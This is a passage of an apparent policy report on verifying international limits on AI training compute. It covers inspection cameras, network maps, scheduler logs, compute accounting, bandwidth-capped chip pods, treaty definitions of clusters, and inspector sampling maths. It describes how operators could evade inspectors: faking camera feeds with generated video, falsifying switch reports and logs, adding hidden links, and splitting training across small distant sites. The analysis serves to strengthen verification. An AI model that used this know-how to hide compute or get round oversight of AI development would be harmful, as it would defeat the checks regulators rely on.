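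An inspection covers a single day, so inspectors need cameras to detect changes between visits. Avellar and Grunewald discuss using cameras to check that exported chips stay where they should be. One precedent they cite is Iraq, where United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that no prohibited activity took place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another to record any tampering, and storing a cryptographic certificate in each camera's hardware to prove which device the footage came from.

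An operator could replace the live camera feed with AI-generated video. One defence, borrowed from nuclear inspections, adds laser scanners that detect movement around guarded items, so the operator would have to fool several systems at once. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective and remote video as moderately effective, but these ratings are their judgments, not test results.

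Cameras would show someone moving a cable between pods, but not a change to the switches' software. An operator could use that software to change which racks exchange data without moving any cables.

### What the network equipment can report

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines which equipment could report how chips are connected. Management software from companies such as NVIDIA already shows operators these connections in detail, but it is unclear whether this software could be secured against an operator who wants to deceive inspectors. Facilities also use equipment from different suppliers, with different tools.

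A server's main processor can detect its own network interfaces but may have no information about the rest of the facility, and a switch has information only about the devices connected directly to it. Inspectors would therefore have to assemble the map from many devices' reports. Each link connects two devices, so a false report from one would conflict with the other's report, but an operator who controls all the devices could falsify both reports.

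The paper proposes giving each chip a secure cryptographic identity, which other chips check before exchanging data with it. If chips also logged these checks, inspectors could use the logs on the chips they sample to see past connections, without relying on the operator's records.

### Allocation logs

For allocation, the best evidence is the scheduler's own log. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud providers use these logs and their billing records to calculate how much computation each customer has used:

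computation = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips

The example run uses 7,200 chips for 30 days, each working at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, for a total of about 7.5 × 10^24 operations. A provider that can't measure utilization would use a standard assumption or estimate it from power use. It would then check the total against the chip-hours it billed and report twice a year.

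These audits are designed to measure how much each customer used, but a scheduler's log normally also lists the trays assigned to each job. Inspectors could combine that list with the wiring to see which pods a job occupied.

How far inspectors can trust the log depends on who is hiding the run. If a customer is hiding it from the provider, the provider has little reason to falsify the log, and the bills provide a second record. If the operator is training its own model, there may be no bill and no other company involved. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents that the exporter or chip owner could falsify.

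Inspectors can at least prevent an operator from rewriting the log undetected after learning which chips they have drawn. In Shavit's scheme, operators regularly report hashes of their training transcripts. If they also reported a hash of the allocation log each day, a log altered later would not match the reported hash.

### Compute accounting

An operator can also leave a job out of the log. Baker and colleagues propose checking for this with compute accounting. Inspectors first re-run some of the declared work on trusted machines to confirm that the operator described it accurately. They then add up all the declared work and compare the total with one estimated from sensors such as power meters.

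If every chip in the example facility is busy for 30 days, the total is 2.16 million chip-days. If the declared jobs account for only 1.944 million, the unexplained 216,000 chip-days equal the entire hidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to have occurred, and note that this is difficult with most methods.

Estimating the total is the hard part. Baker and colleagues list predicting a given job's efficiency and power use as an open problem. Even under the strictest conditions in the energy study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, the upper limit on hidden work was equivalent to about 4,250 of the example facility's chips.

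Compute accounting also can't show whether the log puts each job in the right place. If the operator swapped the rack numbers of two jobs of equal size, the total compute would not change. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the log with the chips they sample. A chip might hold a snapshot from a time when the log lists it as idle or assigns it to a different job.

### Small pods with slow outside links

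Inspectors don't need to reconstruct past connections if the chips never had fast connections outside a small group. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed building this restriction into new chips. The manufacturer would assemble chips into a "fixed set" that could exchange data at high speed only with each other. The chips would stop working if they detected unauthorised changes.

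*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares a fixed set of authorised chips with a cap on how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Only a regulator or another trusted body could change the cap. A cap would make repairs easier, because replacing a failed chip in a fixed set means changing the set. The example facility would replace about 324 chips a year.

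Later in 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adapted the idea for chips already in use. Their design uses small pods of about 128 chips, fewer than two NVL72 racks hold. A network device connects each pod to the outside and has a physical switch with two speed settings, such as 1 megabit and 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors can check the setting on visits and through cameras without seeing the operator's code or models.

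The slow setting is fast enough for a chatbot but far too slow for ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100 chips running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters, can take in about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, which fits within the slow setting's limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. Training the same model with ordinary data parallelism would require each pod to send one gradient per parameter at every step. At two bytes per gradient, that is 810 GB, which would take 75 days at the slow setting. When Meta trained the model on fast links, a whole step took 6.2 seconds.

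Training needs much less bandwidth if it synchronises rarely. The table shows how the limit would affect several versions of such training, assuming that a central server combines the updates and that chips keep computing while they send. Scher and Thiergart's allowance combines 100-fold compression with 100 steps between exchanges. The other two rows for rare exchanges assume the same compression as Covenant-72B.

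| Training method | Data sent per exchange | Time to send it at 1 megabit a second | Computing time between exchanges | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 810 GB | 75 days | 6.2 seconds | About 1 million times |
| Covenant-72B's settings, 30 steps | 11 GB | 25 hours | 3 minutes | About 480 times |
| Scher and Thiergart's allowance, 100 steps | 8.1 GB | 18 hours | 10 minutes | About 105 times |
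| Covenant-72B's compression, 500 steps | 11 GB | 25 hours | 52 minutes | About 29 times |

Even in the last case, a run that would take a month on fast links would take more than two years. The model might also turn out worse. Researchers who left 500 steps between exchanges matched ordinary training on a model of 150 million parameters, but got somewhat worse results at 1.1 billion.

Pipeline parallelism doesn't get around the limit either. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods that each act as one pipeline stage. With a model designed to pass on little data, the link could carry 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

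### Gaps in the bandwidth limit

At the slow setting, loading a new model into a pod would also take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, but an operator could use the same opportunity to share gradients. At 400 gigabits a second, sending 810 GB takes only 16 seconds. The pods would train separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in those tests, so the method might not work well. Inspectors could prevent these exchanges by allowing the fast setting only for data entering the pods, so that the operator could load a model but not send out an update.

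Hidden connections are a more direct way round the limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate.

Inspectors could look for hidden links by sampling pods. If the example facility consisted of 500 small pods of two racks each, the hidden run would need at least 50 of them, and each would need a fast link to the others. A random sample of 28 pods would then have a 95% chance of including at least one with a hidden link. Inspectors would still miss the link if they didn't recognise it or if the operator had removed it beforehand.

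Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in under two years, but it suits only some kinds of work. Services that produce images or video may need more bandwidth than the limit allows. The limit also doesn't stop an operator from using the pods to generate text for training another model elsewhere. If most of the computation in AI development went into producing such text, the limit would slow development much less. A government that left the agreement could quickly remove the limit by changing the network equipment.

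### How the law defines a computing cluster

A legal definition of a computing cluster determines which machines an operator must declare, and therefore which chips inspectors can sample. Two texts define a cluster very differently.

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government. Until officials wrote a fuller definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected directly or through one another at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could together perform 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold takes 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The example facility's 72,000 chips would fall below the threshold at that speed, but would exceed it if each chip were 40% faster.

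MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a far lower limit, covering any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the US order required all of its conditions.

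| Arrangement of H100 chips | US order of 2023 | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 in one data centre, with fast links | Counts | Counts |
| 60,000 in each of two data centres | Neither counts | Both count |
| 120,000 in one data centre, with no link faster than 100 gigabits a second | Does not count | Counts |
| 16 in each of 34 distant sites, training one model over slow links | Does not count | Counts as one cluster |
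| 16 in each of 34 distant sites, with separate jobs and no links | Does not count | Does not count |

Under the US order, an operator could have avoided reporting a cluster by dividing it between sites or slowing its links, though it would still have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors enforcing that kind of cluster definition would need a reliable map of the wiring. The treaty's rule on chips in the same place is easier to check, because inspectors only have to count the chips.

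The treaty's definition of a cluster is weak for distant sites, which count as one cluster only if they work on the same job. Inspectors can't see that from any one site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated runs of up to two years on sites that each had at most the computing power of 16 H100s, joined by ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections. Two such sites, costing $1.6 million in total, could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations for training a new model. Reaching 10^25 would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10^26 would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

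These are simulation results, extrapolated from published experiments at smaller scales. Small sites also can't hold very large models, so the operator would have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 34-site run would produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 6.4 × 10^24 operations.

Limiting memory as well as computing power makes this kind of evasion harder, and Rahman recommends thresholds for both. In the simulation, the cheapest way to match the training of Llama 3.1 405B uses 625 sites with 50 older A100 chips each. Fifty A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s, but their 4,000 GB of memory is over three times the 1,280 GB that the treaty's definition allows. Under that memory limit, a site could have only 16 A100s. Rahman also recommends tracking chips, examining financial records and encouraging whistleblowers,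 none of which depends on a map of the network.

### What a wrong map does to the sample

Suppose the hidden run fills one real pod of the example facility, but the operator's map lists some of that pod's racks under other pods. The map still has ten pods of 100 racks, with the misplaced racks spread evenly over the other nine.

| Racks of the run listed in the wrong pod | One random chip from each listed pod | Three random chips from each listed pod |
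|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 84% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 70% | 97.3% |
| 90 | 65% | 95.8% |

In the last row, each listed pod contains ten of the run's racks, so the map no longer helps inspectors. But they are still at least as likely to detect the run as they would be with the same number of random chips. The proof that spreading a run can't defeat a sample divided by pod applies to any division of the facility into groups, even groups unrelated to the network. The operator therefore can't gain more by falsifying the map than by spreading the run evenly over real pods.

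Inspectors lose this protection if they sample less because they assume the map is right. Sampling one chip per pod would be enough if every large run filled a pod, but with the worst map it misses the run 35% of the time. Inspectors who doubt the map could instead divide the hall by rows of racks, which they can see for themselves.

A wrong map causes more trouble after sampling finds part of a large training run, because inspectors who search only the pod listed on the map will underestimate the run's size. The same would happen if the operator had spread the run over several pods.

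The worst error in a map is to leave out racks. If the map omits all 100 of the run's racks, inspectors can't find the run by sampling from it. If it omits 50, they have a 79% chance of finding the run with a random sample of 29 listed chips, compared with 95% if the map is complete. Inspectors can guard against this by counting the racks in the hall, or by choosing racks on the floor and checking that each one is on the map. Purchase records are less useful. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export records show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many it has on site. Only data centres in one special export programme have to keep inventory logs and report on them every six months.
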